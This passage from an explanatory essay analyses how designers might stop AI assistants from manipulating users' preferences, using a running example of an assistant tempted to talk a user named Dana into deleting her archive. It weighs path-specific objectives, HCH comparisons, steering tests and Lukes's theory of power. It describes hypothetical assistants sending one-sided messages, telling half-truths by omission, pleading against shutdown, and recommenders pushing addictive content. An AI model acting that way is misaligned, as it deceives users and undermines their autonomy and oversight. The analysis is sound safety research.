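The references so far remove the agent from the whole counterfactual world or replace it with something else. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the agent's actions and cuts only their effect on the person. It divides the state into a robust part $S$, which the agent may use to earn reward, and a *delicate* part $Z$, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example of a delicate part. In Dana's case, $S$ covers her files and $Z$ is her weight.

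The next step is to draw a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with nodes for the agent's actions $A$, the parts of the state and the rewards $R$, and arrows showing which directly affect which. Three paths from an action to a reward matter here:

$$A_t \to S_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$$

$$A_t \to Z_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$$

$$A_t \to Z_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+2}$$

Along the top path, the assistant deletes a file and collects its reward. Along the middle path, it sends a message that lowers Dana's weight, which lowers the penalty. Along the bottom path, the message leads Dana to delete the archive herself. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it has a reason to influence that variable as a means to reward. It can have this incentive only if some path leads from its action through the variable to a reward. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to analyse agents that optimise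 one step at a time, and shows they have no such incentive over later states. Farquhar and colleagues instead let the agent plan many steps ahead and cut the arrows that lead into $Z$.

| Arrow | What it means for Dana | In the model that scores the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $A_t \to S_{t+1}$ | The assistant changes her files | Kept |
| $A_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | The assistant's messages change her weight | Cut |
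| $S_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | The state of her files changes her weight | Cut |
| $Z_t \to Z_{t+1}$ | Her weight carries over and drifts | Kept |
| $Z_t \to S_{t+1}$ | Her weight affects what she does with her files | Kept |
| $Z_t \to R_t$ | Her weight sets the penalty | Kept |

Without the second cut, the assistant could still influence Dana indirectly, for example by making the archive slow to open until she got tired of it.

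To score a possible action $a$, the designer first picks a default action $\bar a$, such as staying silent, and estimates the values $\bar z$ that the delicate state would take after it. The designer then simulates what $a$ does to the robust state while holding the delicate state at $\bar z$. In simplified notation, the *path-specific objective* is

$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n \ge 1} R\big(S_{t+n}(a, \bar z),\; \bar z_{t+n}\big)\Big]$$

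where $S_{t+n}(a, \bar z)$ is the robust state $n$ steps later if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts as expected afterwards. The agent takes the highest-scoring action, and the procedure starts again from the state it has reached.

If the assistant considers the twelve messages before sending any, the simulated Dana stays at 0.7 whatever the assistant writes. Persuading her and then deleting the archive scores −3, the same as deleting it without messaging her. The method also handles the earlier case where Dana plans to switch the assistant off at the end of the month. If $Z$ includes her opinion of the assistant, the simulated Dana switches it off regardless of what it tells her, so the assistant has nothing to gain by pleading. The designer doesn't need to tune a weight $k$ for this.

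Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose $\bar z$. The most principled is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is too hard, the designer can specify a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves, or fix the state at its current value. In all three, $\bar z$ must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive comes back. Estimating these effects over more than one step also requires assumptions that experiments can't check.

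Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge him into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate, so in its scoring model he stays on the path, and it takes the long way. When the agent was made to act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged him into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent can respond to changes it did not aim for.

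The same flexibility is worrying when the delicate state is a person's mind. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence the overseer, but it gives the assistant no reason to avoid doing so as a side effect. Suppose the assistant earns reward for short, readable summaries, and those that mention storage costs happen to be the shortest. It writes them because they are short, but they still lower Dana's weight to 0.1. At the next decision, the procedure starts from her current weight, so deleting the archive scores +3.

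Farquhar and colleagues tested the three ways of choosing $\bar z$ in an existing simulation of a recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. All three ways reduced the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. But a good deal of drift remained. Even a random policy caused some, and accurate recommenders caused more because they kept showing people the same topics.

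For this reason, they add a condition that the delicate state be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since people already live with influences from many directions, but they offer no way to prove stability. Carroll and colleagues are less hopeful about recommender systems, which can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways even when a method stops them from reasoning about manipulation.

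A designer may therefore want to know whether an influence was a means or a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intentions by how it would adapt its behaviour if something in its environment were different. In one example, a recommender can keep a user watching either by matching her taste or by showing her addictive content. The test replaces her with a user whom addictive content doesn't tempt. A recommender that relied on addiction would have to choose different content, while one that matched her taste could keep showing the same content. For Dana's assistant, the designer could simulate a Dana whose weight never changes and check whether the assistant still sends the messages. It would still send the summaries about storage costs, since their effect on her was accidental.

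Adding a preference-shift penalty would discourage accidental influence, but it would also restore part of the incentive that the path-specific objective removed. The penalty depends on Dana's actual weight, so the assistant's actions could again affect its reward through her weight. The assistant would then have a reason to keep her weight wherever the reference puts it. Under the never-switched-on reference, it would even have a reason to talk her out of things she has learned.

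### When the uninfluenced preferences are bad ones

Every reference that excludes the agent's influence also excludes its help, and without that help some people would go on drinking or discriminating against their neighbours. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where existing preferences encode addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervening in such cases may be necessary to preserve a person's agency. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks about a milder case, whether an AI should help someone smoke if she values smoking only because she falsely believes it hardly affects her health.

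The outcome penalty counts only losses, which is part of the answer. It penalizes an assistant for throwing away the smoker's cigarettes but gives the assistant no reason to buy her more. Counting only losses doesn't help much when leaving things alone is itself the problem, as it may be with an addiction.

A designer can go further and use *informed* preferences, those the person would hold if her beliefs were accurate. The smoker's reference would then be what they would prefer if they knew the risks. Dana's reference weight on the archive would fall if she had overlooked a second copy and rise if she had forgotten that it contains a lease. Someone has to decide which beliefs are accurate, which is harder for political beliefs than for beliefs about what an archive contains. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial solution, because people's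 preferences also change through drift, deliberate choice or personal transformation, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. If Dana stops caring about old files after her children leave home, more facts won't show whether to use her earlier or later weight.

The designer could also ask Dana how she wants to change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and highlight people's preferences about how their own preferences change. If Dana says at the outset that she would like to become less attached to old files, the designer could lower her reference weight at the pace she chooses. The designer would have to record this wish before the assistant could influence it, so, like her frozen weight of 0.8, it may become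 outdated.

Carroll and colleagues avoid choosing a single set of preferences. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Among such policies, they look for one that no other improves on for every possible version of the person. If the net scores above stand for Dana's own evaluations, deleting the archive fails because it scores −4 at a weight of 0.8, even though it scores +3 at 0.1. Compressing the archive without losing anything would pass. This rule allows influence when every version of her would welcome it. But in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, inaction is the only policy that passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect the same in many real cases. The rule would probably not help an addict who could come to want either sobriety or another drink.

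## Letting honest information through

The earlier example of the second copy of Dana's archive shows the problem with excluding all of the assistant's influence. Suppose the copy is complete and sits on a backup drive. Once Dana knows about it, her weight is 0.2 and she would accept deletion, but the reference stays at 0.7 and deletion still scores −3. The assistant gains nothing by telling her, so if writing the message lowers its score at all, it scores better by staying silent. A preference-shift penalty would lower the score for telling her even further.

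Max Harms accepted this problem in order to have a stopgap. In 2024 he admitted that he couldn't formally separate good counsel from manipulation, and suggested penalizing both by comparing a person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only *terminal* values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could tell him that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his objection.

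Harms's distinction helps with the archive. Dana mostly wants her records to survive, and she keeps the archive because she thinks it is the only set. A designer could hold her concern for the records fixed and check separately what is on the backup drive. The penalty would then be about 2, whether or not anyone had told her about the copy. But Dana may also be attached to the original for its own sake, and she may not know how much of her 0.7 comes from each motive. The rule also blocks true information about pigs, which some people would be glad to have.

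### Comparing an action with a plain statement

A short forum proposal, which its author called half-baked, instead compares the agent's action with doing nothing *plus* a plain statement of the information. The comparison uses *HCH* ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an idealized process that Paul Christiano described in *Humans consulting HCH*. In this process, Dana has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She can therefore consult a simulated copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

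An action $a$ has low influence, apart from conveying the statement $x$, if

$$\text{HCH}(q)\,|\,a \;\approx\; \text{HCH}(x, q)\,|\,\varnothing$$

over a distribution of questions $q$. On the left, the agent has taken action $a$, and the resulting Dana answers $q$ with the help of her simulated copies. On the right, the agent has taken the null action $\varnothing$, and an otherwise uninfluenced Dana reads $x$ before answering the same question. The vertical bar means "given that the agent does this", and $\approx$ means that the two sets of answers are nearly the same.

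This example uses a single question, "How much is the archive worth to you, from 0 to 10?", and assumes that consulting her copies doesn't change the weight Dana gives the archive. The 6.5 in the second row is an assumption about how being told only the storage cost would affect her.

| What the assistant does | Answer afterwards | Plain statement $x$ | Answer after doing nothing plus $x$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
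| Tells Dana about the copy | 2 | "A complete copy is on the backup drive." | 2 |
| Sends twelve one-sided messages | 1 | "Storing the archive costs a little each month." | 6.5 |

In the first row the answers match, so the assistant has only informed her. In the second row they differ by 5.5, which the information doesn't explain.

A designer can use the right-hand answer as the reference in either penalty. After the honest message, the reference weight is 0.2, the shift penalty is zero and deleting the archive scores $4 - 2 = +2$. After the one-sided messages, the reference weight is 0.65 and deleting scores −2.5. The assistant now has a reason to tell Dana about the copy, because it can then delete the archive and gain 2.

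### Objections to the HCH measure

The first weakness, which the author himself pointed out, is that $x$ may be manipulative. If the designer lets $x$ be the full text of the twelve messages, an uninfluenced Dana who reads them may also end up at 0.1, and the two sides match. He claimed only that the measure limits manipulation to what a text can do to a careful reader. This would still exclude threats and exhaustion, provided that $x$ describes what the agent actually did. A commenter asked what would ensure that it does. If any $x$ is allowed, the agent could pull a gun on someone whenever an argument could have left him in the same state. The designer therefore needs a rule for which statement counts as a fair equivalent of each action.

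A small change in the answers can have large consequences. Deleting the archive is worthwhile when Dana's weight is below 0.4, so a loose reading of $\approx$ would let the assistant change the decision by moving her weight from 0.41 to 0.39. The choice of questions also matters, because a strong optimizer could preserve the answers while changing nearly everything else about the person. Dana might still say "7" when asked about the archive after the assistant has talked her into handing over her passwords. One reply suggested asking whether she approves of each part of the agent's policy, which would reveal this if someone thought to ask about the passwords.

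The author chose HCH because it measures Dana's considered judgment, and he most wanted to protect people's long-term preferences. But the real Dana doesn't consult simulated copies before she clicks "delete". If the effect of the one-sided messages would wear off after an hour's thought, HCH's answers barely change, and the measure shows little influence even if the real Dana approves the deletion without taking that hour.

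Comparing only the endpoints can miss what happened in between. Suppose the assistant talks Dana down from 0.7 to 0.1, gets her to cancel her backup service, and then talks her back up to 0.7. Her answers about the archive are the same as if it had done nothing. A commenter suggested that impact is more like distance travelled than displacement. By that measure her weight has moved by 1.2, although its net change is zero. Applying the HCH comparison to each message would come closer to measuring that distance, but the designer would need a fair $x$ for every step.

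The most awkward objection is that an agent that can compute HCH could ask it what to do. It could ask Dana's idealized judgment "Should I delete the archive?" and would hardly need an impact penalty. The author replied that the agent might not have to compute HCH. He hoped, though he had no strong arguments for it, that showing that a plan changes HCH *only through certain information* would be easier for an AI than working out HCH's answers. A programmer can often see, without running the program, that an edit affects only one function, so the hope is reasonable for a one-line message about a backup drive. It is much less convincing for a month of conversation, because each reply depends on how Dana took the previous one.

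Nobody can compute HCH exactly. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a designer could train one system to predict a person's answers, train a second on the output of the first, and so on, but would reach HCH only after infinitely many rounds. If the designer uses an approximation, the agent can hide any manipulation smaller than the approximation's error.

### Selective truth

Now suppose the copy on the backup drive lacks five years of records. The assistant writes, "There's a copy of the archive on the backup drive." This is true, but Dana takes it to mean a complete copy, and her weight falls to 0.2. If the assistant had mentioned the gap, her weight would have fallen only to 0.6. Deleting the archive scores +2 at a weight of 0.2 and −2 at 0.6.

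The HCH measure doesn't detect the omission if $x$ is the sentence the assistant wrote, because an uninfluenced Dana would read it the same way. The simulated Danas might wonder whether the copy is complete, but they know only what she knows. The measure does detect the omission if $x$ includes the missing years, because the answers are then 2 and 6.

Exempting honest information also encourages this kind of omission. The assistant gains from what Dana learns only if it lowers her weight, so it has a reason to tell her about the copy but no reason to mention the missing years, or a forgotten lease that makes the original valuable.

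*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a fitness assistant, trained to maximize engagement, that doesn't mention the risks of excessive exercise.

A rule against leaving things out would be unworkable. Stuart Armstrong, in *how much can value learning be disentangled*, points out that an honest explainer also simplifies, omits details and emphasizes some points over others, especially when talking to someone less intelligent. An AI could even manipulate people while telling them the whole truth, by choosing the order in which it presents the facts. The only difference he could find between explanation and manipulation was whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better.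 But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing it rewards the AI for producing a particular state of mind.

Better understanding may not be enough either. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a gambler choosing between two slot machines. He expects the first to pay 1 per play and the second to pay 2, but they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. He is too optimistic about both but prefers the right one. If someone shows him a long run of genuine results from the second machine only, he learns that it pays about 2/3. His beliefs are now more accurate, but he still thinks the first pays 1, so he switches to it and earns 1/6 less per play.

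The gambler and Dana were each missing a fact that would have changed their minds back. A designer could therefore require $x$ to include any known fact that would substantially reverse the effect of the rest of $x$. This is more practical than requiring the whole truth, but it relies on the assistant to report what it knows. Harms's distinction avoids this problem in Dana's case. If the penalty depends on her concern for the records and on what the backup drive contains, the missing years count against deletion regardless of what the assistant has said.

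Armstrong concluded that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and explanation, although extreme manipulation is still recognizably different. He suggested banning particular practices and giving the AI values close to ours, so that it has less to gain by manipulating us.

### Steering someone whatever she wanted

Another test is whether the outcome depends on what the person wanted at the start. If a shopper asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would have ended up with blue ones whatever she had wanted, the AI has probably manipulated her. If it had only informed her, a shopper with different tastes would have left with different shoes. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed the same test for separating counsel from manipulation, and noted that it applies to how the AI makes decisions, not to any particular words. The sentence about the backup drive could therefore be counsel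 from one assistant and manipulation from another.

A designer could apply the test by running the assistant with several simulated Danas who start at different weights. The assistant fails if it keeps writing to each Dana until her weight is below 0.4. It also fails if it searches for whichever true facts will bring each Dana's weight below 0.4, so the test can detect selective truth that an HCH comparison would miss.

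However, the test wrongly condemns information that would convince anyone. If every version of Dana would accept deletion on learning of a complete copy, the test condemns telling her about it, because they all reach the same outcome. The commenter recognized that good advice should sometimes lead different people to the same answer. Teaching has the same problem, because a good mathematics teacher tries to bring every pupil to the correct proof. For this reason, Byrnes rejects the related idea that an AI should have no stake in what people end up wanting. He wants AI to explain new and unintuitive things, and he doubts that it can do so without caring whether its listeners understand. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that tries to make people understand something is also trying, to some extent, to influence what they want.

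The test also lets some manipulation through. If the assistant sends everyone the same eight one-sided messages, Dana drops to 0.3 if she starts at 0.7, and to 0.5 if she starts at 0.9. Deletion is worthwhile only in the first case, so the outcome depends on the person and the assistant passes. The commenter gave a subtler example, in which an AI lets someone's reactions determine the choice between pink ponies and magenta mermaids, and then manipulates her in the opposite direction. The outcome depends on her a little, but much less than it would with real advice.

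### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't offer a single test. They identify four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ, and describe problems with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. This definition doesn't separate honesty from trickery, because once the penalty exempts honest information, the assistant gets more reward by telling Dana about the copy. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, for example when a language model imitates manipulative text from its training data.

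A system has *intent* if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. One definition, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefits from it. A system that sends an honest message about the copy could meet all four conditions. Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as the summaries that mention storage costs only because the shortest ones happen to mention them. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, leave intent out of their definition. They say an agent manipulates a person if it bypasses her reasoning, gives her a faulty mental state or puts her under pressure, and she responds in a way that benefits the agent as a result. They acknowledge that this may be too broad, since it can include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking.

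*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. On the view that manipulation must be covert, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. Covertness remains central to recent work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert and as bypassing deliberation, unlike persuasion by reasons a person can consciously evaluate. The covertness criterion fits the half-truth about the backup drive well, because Dana doesn't know that the assistant has left something out. But she also doesn't know how the assistant was trained or why it chose to write to her, and if that counts, its honest messages are covert too. Some manipulation isn't covert at all. Kenton and colleagues mention charm, peer pressure and emotional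 blackmail, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites the philosopher Michael Klenk's argument that the criterion has counterexamples.

*Harm* is the axis designers care most about, but some influence that looks manipulative may be beneficial. For instance, changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to keep the default. Whether that harms them depends on how much we value their deciding for themselves.

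The next table compares three tests on five cases. "Allows" means the test lets the change in Dana's mind lower the reference weight. The results in the HCH column are based on the assumption that $x$ is a plain version of what the assistant said, and in the last column influence is manipulation only if all four axes are present.

| Case | HCH measure | Steering test | All four axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
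| News of a complete copy that would convince any Dana | Allows | Blocks, wrongly | Allows |
| Eight one-sided messages, the same for everyone | Blocks | Allows, wrongly | Blocks |
| A half-truth about the copy that would not convince every Dana | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly | Blocks |
| Short summaries that mention storage costs by accident | Blocks | Allows, wrongly | Allows, wrongly |
| Open emotional pressure until any Dana gives in | Blocks | Blocks | Allows, wrongly |

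A designer could combine the tests and exempt only influence that passes both the HCH measure and the four axes. The HCH measure would sort every case correctly except the half-truth, which the axes would catch. But the combination depends heavily on the harm axis, which requires judging whether Dana is worse off. If the archive is deleted after she hears honest news of the copy, her loss is 7 by her uninfluenced weight of 0.7, which looks like harm, but 2 by her informed weight of 0.2. The designer must therefore decide that the news was a legitimate influence before the axis can give the right answer.

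Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The second answer is weak evidence because, as Byrnes observes, a brainwashed person would be very happy to have been brainwashed. The first answer is more useful if the designer records it in advance, like Dana's wish to become less attached to old files. Dana could say, for example, that news of a backup should count only if it comes with a list of what the backup is missing.

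## Deciding where the search for uninfluenced preferences stops

Dana's reference weight of 0.7 leaves out only her assistant's influence. A designer who asks whether 0.7 is really Dana's own preference faces three *regresses*, questions that come back after every answer. The first is *historical*. If the designer also removes the influence of last year's version of the assistant, Dana's employer and advertisers have still shaped her views. The second concerns *standards*. Somebody has to judge which of these influences were illegitimate, and other influences may have shaped that person's judgement too. The third concerns *reflection*. The designer could use what Dana would want after careful thought, but her conclusion may depend on how somebody arranges the thinking.

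### Removing one influence after another

Suppose last year's version of the assistant kept reminding Dana about clutter, her employer makes staff clear out old files, and a backup company spent years frightening her with adverts about lost family records. The table removes these influences one at a time. The weights are again assumptions.

| What the designer removes | Dana's reference weight | Net score for deleting |
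| --- | --- | --- |
| This assistant | 0.7 | −3 |
| Also last year's version | 0.8 | −4 |
| Also her employer's rule | 0.9 | −5 |
| Also the backup adverts | 0.3 | +1 |
| Also her upbringing | No clear answer | No clear answer |

Removing more influences doesn't bring the designer steadily closer to a truer preference. The reminders and the employer's rule lowered the weight Dana gave the archive, and the adverts raised it, so whether the assistant may delete the archive depends on where the designer stops. If the designer also removed the influence of Dana's upbringing, Dana might have no view about archives.

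Any weight that the messages can't change, whether 0.7, 0.9 or 0.3, removes the assistant's motive for sending one-sided messages equally well. The choice of weight matters only if the designer also wants the penalty to reflect what the archive is worth to Dana. At 0.3, the assistant can delete the archive on the first day without writing to her.

### Lukes on what people would otherwise want

Political theorists have argued about a similar question since the 1970s. Steven Lukes's 1974 essay *Power: A Radical View*, reprinted with replies to its critics in *Power* (2005), is about people who willingly comply with arrangements that harm them. Lukes argued that the most effective kind of power shapes what people want so that no dispute arises, and that earlier researchers missed it because they looked for power in open disputes, by recording who got their way.

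Lukes needs a counterfactual to call this power rather than agreement. If A and B openly disagree and A wins, we can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. If B never objects, we need other evidence of what B would have wanted without A, and an account of how A prevented it. Lukes appeals to B's *real interests*, which B identifies by "exercising choice under conditions of relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A's power. He gives democratic participation as an example of these conditions. If the assistant is A and Dana is B, Dana's real interests are close to her reference preferences, although relative autonomy seems to require more than the assistant's absence.

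Lukes's best case comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on one company, US Steel, whose reputation for power kept the subject off the agenda for years without the company having to do much. Lukes thinks the counterfactual is well supported here. Hardly anyone disputes that being poisoned is bad, it is plausible that informed residents would have wanted clean air if they could keep their jobs, and East Chicago provides a comparison.

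Most cases are harder. People who accept a low position in a caste system, for example, may simply have different values from the observer. Lukes suggests looking at what they do when the power over them weakens or they get a chance to escape. In India, lower castes often took opportunities to rise, and many people at the very bottom converted to religions that preached equality. He accepts that such evidence is never conclusive.

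The critics he quotes doubted that anyone could specify the counterfactual. Alan Bradshaw argued in 1976 that trying to do so brings us closer and closer to a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena", which is the problem with the last row of the table. Ted Benton asked in 1981 how we would know that A had withdrawn enough power, and how we could rule out influence from some third source, C. He also asked why relative autonomy should be the privileged condition, when an outside observer has to choose it. The observer is then ascribing interests to B, although Lukes had said that B should identify them. Benton also doubted that someone raised under radically different social practices would still be the same person.

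In 2005 Lukes conceded that his view needs a standpoint outside the person's current beliefs, because otherwise nobody could say that power had shaped those beliefs. But he denied that the observer has privileged access to the truth. He argued that what counts as a real interest depends on the purpose and methods of the explanation, which the observer has to defend, and that no canonical list of interests settles every case. He also pointed to women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, described by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose members quickly stopped endorsing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Lukes considers this compelling evidence if one can show that no third source was pressuring the women.

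That condition concedes Benton's point about C but makes it more manageable. Someone who rejects the evidence from the women's groups should be able to say who C was and what C did. A designer could likewise keep 0.7 as Dana's reference until someone identifies a particular further influence and gives a reason to remove it. The 0.7 might still reflect other people's power, but that possibility alone wouldn't be enough to reopen the question.

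The reply about purposes also helps. Lukes wants to explain why whole populations comply with domination, so he needs an account of their interests that holds up against rival explanations. A designer who only wants to stop an assistant from gaining by manipulation can use a much weaker account.

### The same numbers with two stories

The regress of standards would be less of a problem if a designer could read the right standard off a good enough model of the person. Carroll and colleagues give an argument against this in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. In their model, the person can reach any state of mind $\theta$ in a set $\Theta$, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the rule for change is

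$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so an action can change the world, the person or both. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every $R_\theta$.

The earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories is ambiguous in this sense. Besides rating the theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced one, Bob rates a step in which the AI leaves him alone at 10 and −100 respectively. If he starts in his natural state, the totals over ten steps are:

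| How the designer scores the steps | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By his natural preferences | 100 | −1,000 |
| By his influenced preferences | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| By the preferences he holds at each step | 100 | 800 |

Most people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. A nudge energises her, and she then gives −100 to being left alone and +100 to a nudge, even for times when she would be tired and not want one. These numbers and the rules for how she changes are the same as Bob's, but many people would now favour the influenced preferences because they think Diana would rather be her energised self.

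If we should listen to the natural version of Bob and the energised version of Diana, then no general rule that uses only the numbers can be right about both. Carroll and colleagues imagine an environment that randomly starts as one case or the other, where any such rule must fail in at least one. They don't insist that we should listen to energised Diana, since nudging her may be paternalistic. Their argument only requires that the two cases could deserve different answers.

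One reply is that the model is incomplete, and that the two cases would no longer be identical if it recorded that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. Recording those facts also requires someone to decide which beliefs are false and which changes are healthy, which brings back the regress of standards.

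Another reply is that natural Bob should have given a more extreme number. If he valued being shown conspiracy theories at −2,000, leaving him alone would score higher over ten steps, even if each step were scored by his preferences at that step. But influenced Bob could then raise his own number, natural Bob could respond with a more extreme one, and so on without end.

Carroll and colleagues prove that any standard that scores whole histories, including how the person changes, can be turned into an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function. The designer records the full history in the state and gives the agent its entire score at the end. The designer must still choose the standard, but training can then implement it in principle.

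A penalty based on reference preferences uses the preferences of natural Bob and tired Diana, because those are the ones they would hold without the AI. This looks right for Bob, but whether it is right for Diana depends on what one thinks of the way personal trainers influence what their clients want.

### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives on small examples like these. The next table gives the best policy under each objective in four of them. Derek is the man from the earlier example who badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. In the last column, a recommender can offer clickbait or ordinary news. A reader enjoys the clickbait at first, but it makes her lose trust in the recommendations. Offering ordinary news counts as inaction.

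| Preferences that score each step | Bob | Diana | Derek | Reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those held at that step | Influence | Influence | Leave alone | News until the last step |
| Those held at the end | Influence | Influence | Influence until the last step | News |
| Those held at the start | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait |
| Those the person would hold without the AI | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait |
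| Those held at that step, with no change allowed in how preferences evolve | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Those held at that step, planning one step ahead | Leave alone | Leave alone | Influence | Clickbait at first |
| One set that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| All reachable preferences, which must agree | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

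The fourth row is the closest to reference preferences. Its formula weights each reward function by the probability that the person would hold it at that time under the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. The clickbait example shows a weakness of this objective. Without the clickbait, the reader would have gone on trusting the recommendations, and a reader who trusts them gives clickbait a high rating. The recommender therefore keeps offering it and keeps receiving that high rating, long after the real reader has become disillusioned. An outcome penalty at the same reference preferences would have the same blind spot. It would record no loss, because the reader whose preferences it uses never gets tired of clickbait.

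Carroll and colleagues judge that scoring by the preferences held at each step fails Bob, and that scoring by those held at the end fails both Bob and Derek. They think the usual way of training language models on people's ratings is closest to scoring by the end, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Scoring by the preferences held at the start, by those the person would have held without the AI, or by one step at a time fails Derek and the reader. Only the methods in the fifth and eighth rows avoid a clear failure in all four examples, because they lead to inaction every time. The fifth is close to setting Kanwal and Tran's cap on influence to zero.

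Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examined risks either undesirable influence or too much caution. Their examples are good evidence that each objective can fail, but little evidence of how often it would fail in practice, because the examples are tiny and the researchers built them to expose problems. The researchers also acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts. However, the designer in these examples already knows every set of preferences and how each one changes, so better measurement wouldn't remove the failures.

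### Where reflection stops

In the seventh row, the designer can pick one set of preferences, and an obvious candidate is what the person would want after ideal reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier described an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. Carroll and colleagues point out that no real person can reach such a state, so nobody can ask a person in that state what she wants. They also doubt that each person has a single "true" reward function.

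The result of even modest reflection can depend on how it is arranged. Suppose Dana spends an evening thinking about the archive. If she begins with the storage bills, she ends at 0.35, and if she begins with her mother's letters, she ends at 0.6. Deletion gains 0.5 in the first case and loses 2 in the second. The designer could ask Dana which order she would choose after thinking about it, but her answer may also depend on how she does that thinking. HCH, the idealised process of consulting copies of herself, is one possible arrangement, but specifying it doesn't establish that it's better than an evening with an old friend. Longer reflection doesn't necessarily help either, because Benton's doubt about whether she is the same person also applies to a Dana who has thought for a thousand years.

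A designer can let Dana choose the arrangement before the assistant starts, and then keep to her choice. The choice is still somewhat arbitrary, but the assistant can't steer it. The designer could also try several arrangements and use reflection only where they all lead to the same decision. Results of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 would all protect the archive, so it wouldn't matter which arrangement was best.

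### A date, a share of responsibility or a public standard

The simplest way to stop the historical regress is to choose a *fixed date*. The designer removes the influence of AI systems after that date and keeps everything that happened before it. Dana's preferences can still change after that date for her own reasons. The assistant can't alter the past, and anyone can check which date the designer used.

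But the date preserves whatever came before it, including any belief in conspiracies that Bob already held. The comparison also becomes harder to imagine over time. The designer can easily picture a month without AI influence, but after ten years would have to work out what Dana's colleagues, newspapers and employer would have been like without it. Bradshaw's objection becomes more serious as the gap grows.

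Another rule limits the penalty to *this agent's contribution*. Lukes offers a reason for such a limit. He locates power in order to assign responsibility, so he attributes it only to those who could have acted differently and could have found out what their actions would do. A drug company that fails to check whether its product is dangerous exercises power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not do so in this way before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An impact penalty doesn't have to assign blame, so it can also cover accidental effects on Dana that nobody could have predicted, provided that somebody can estimate them later.

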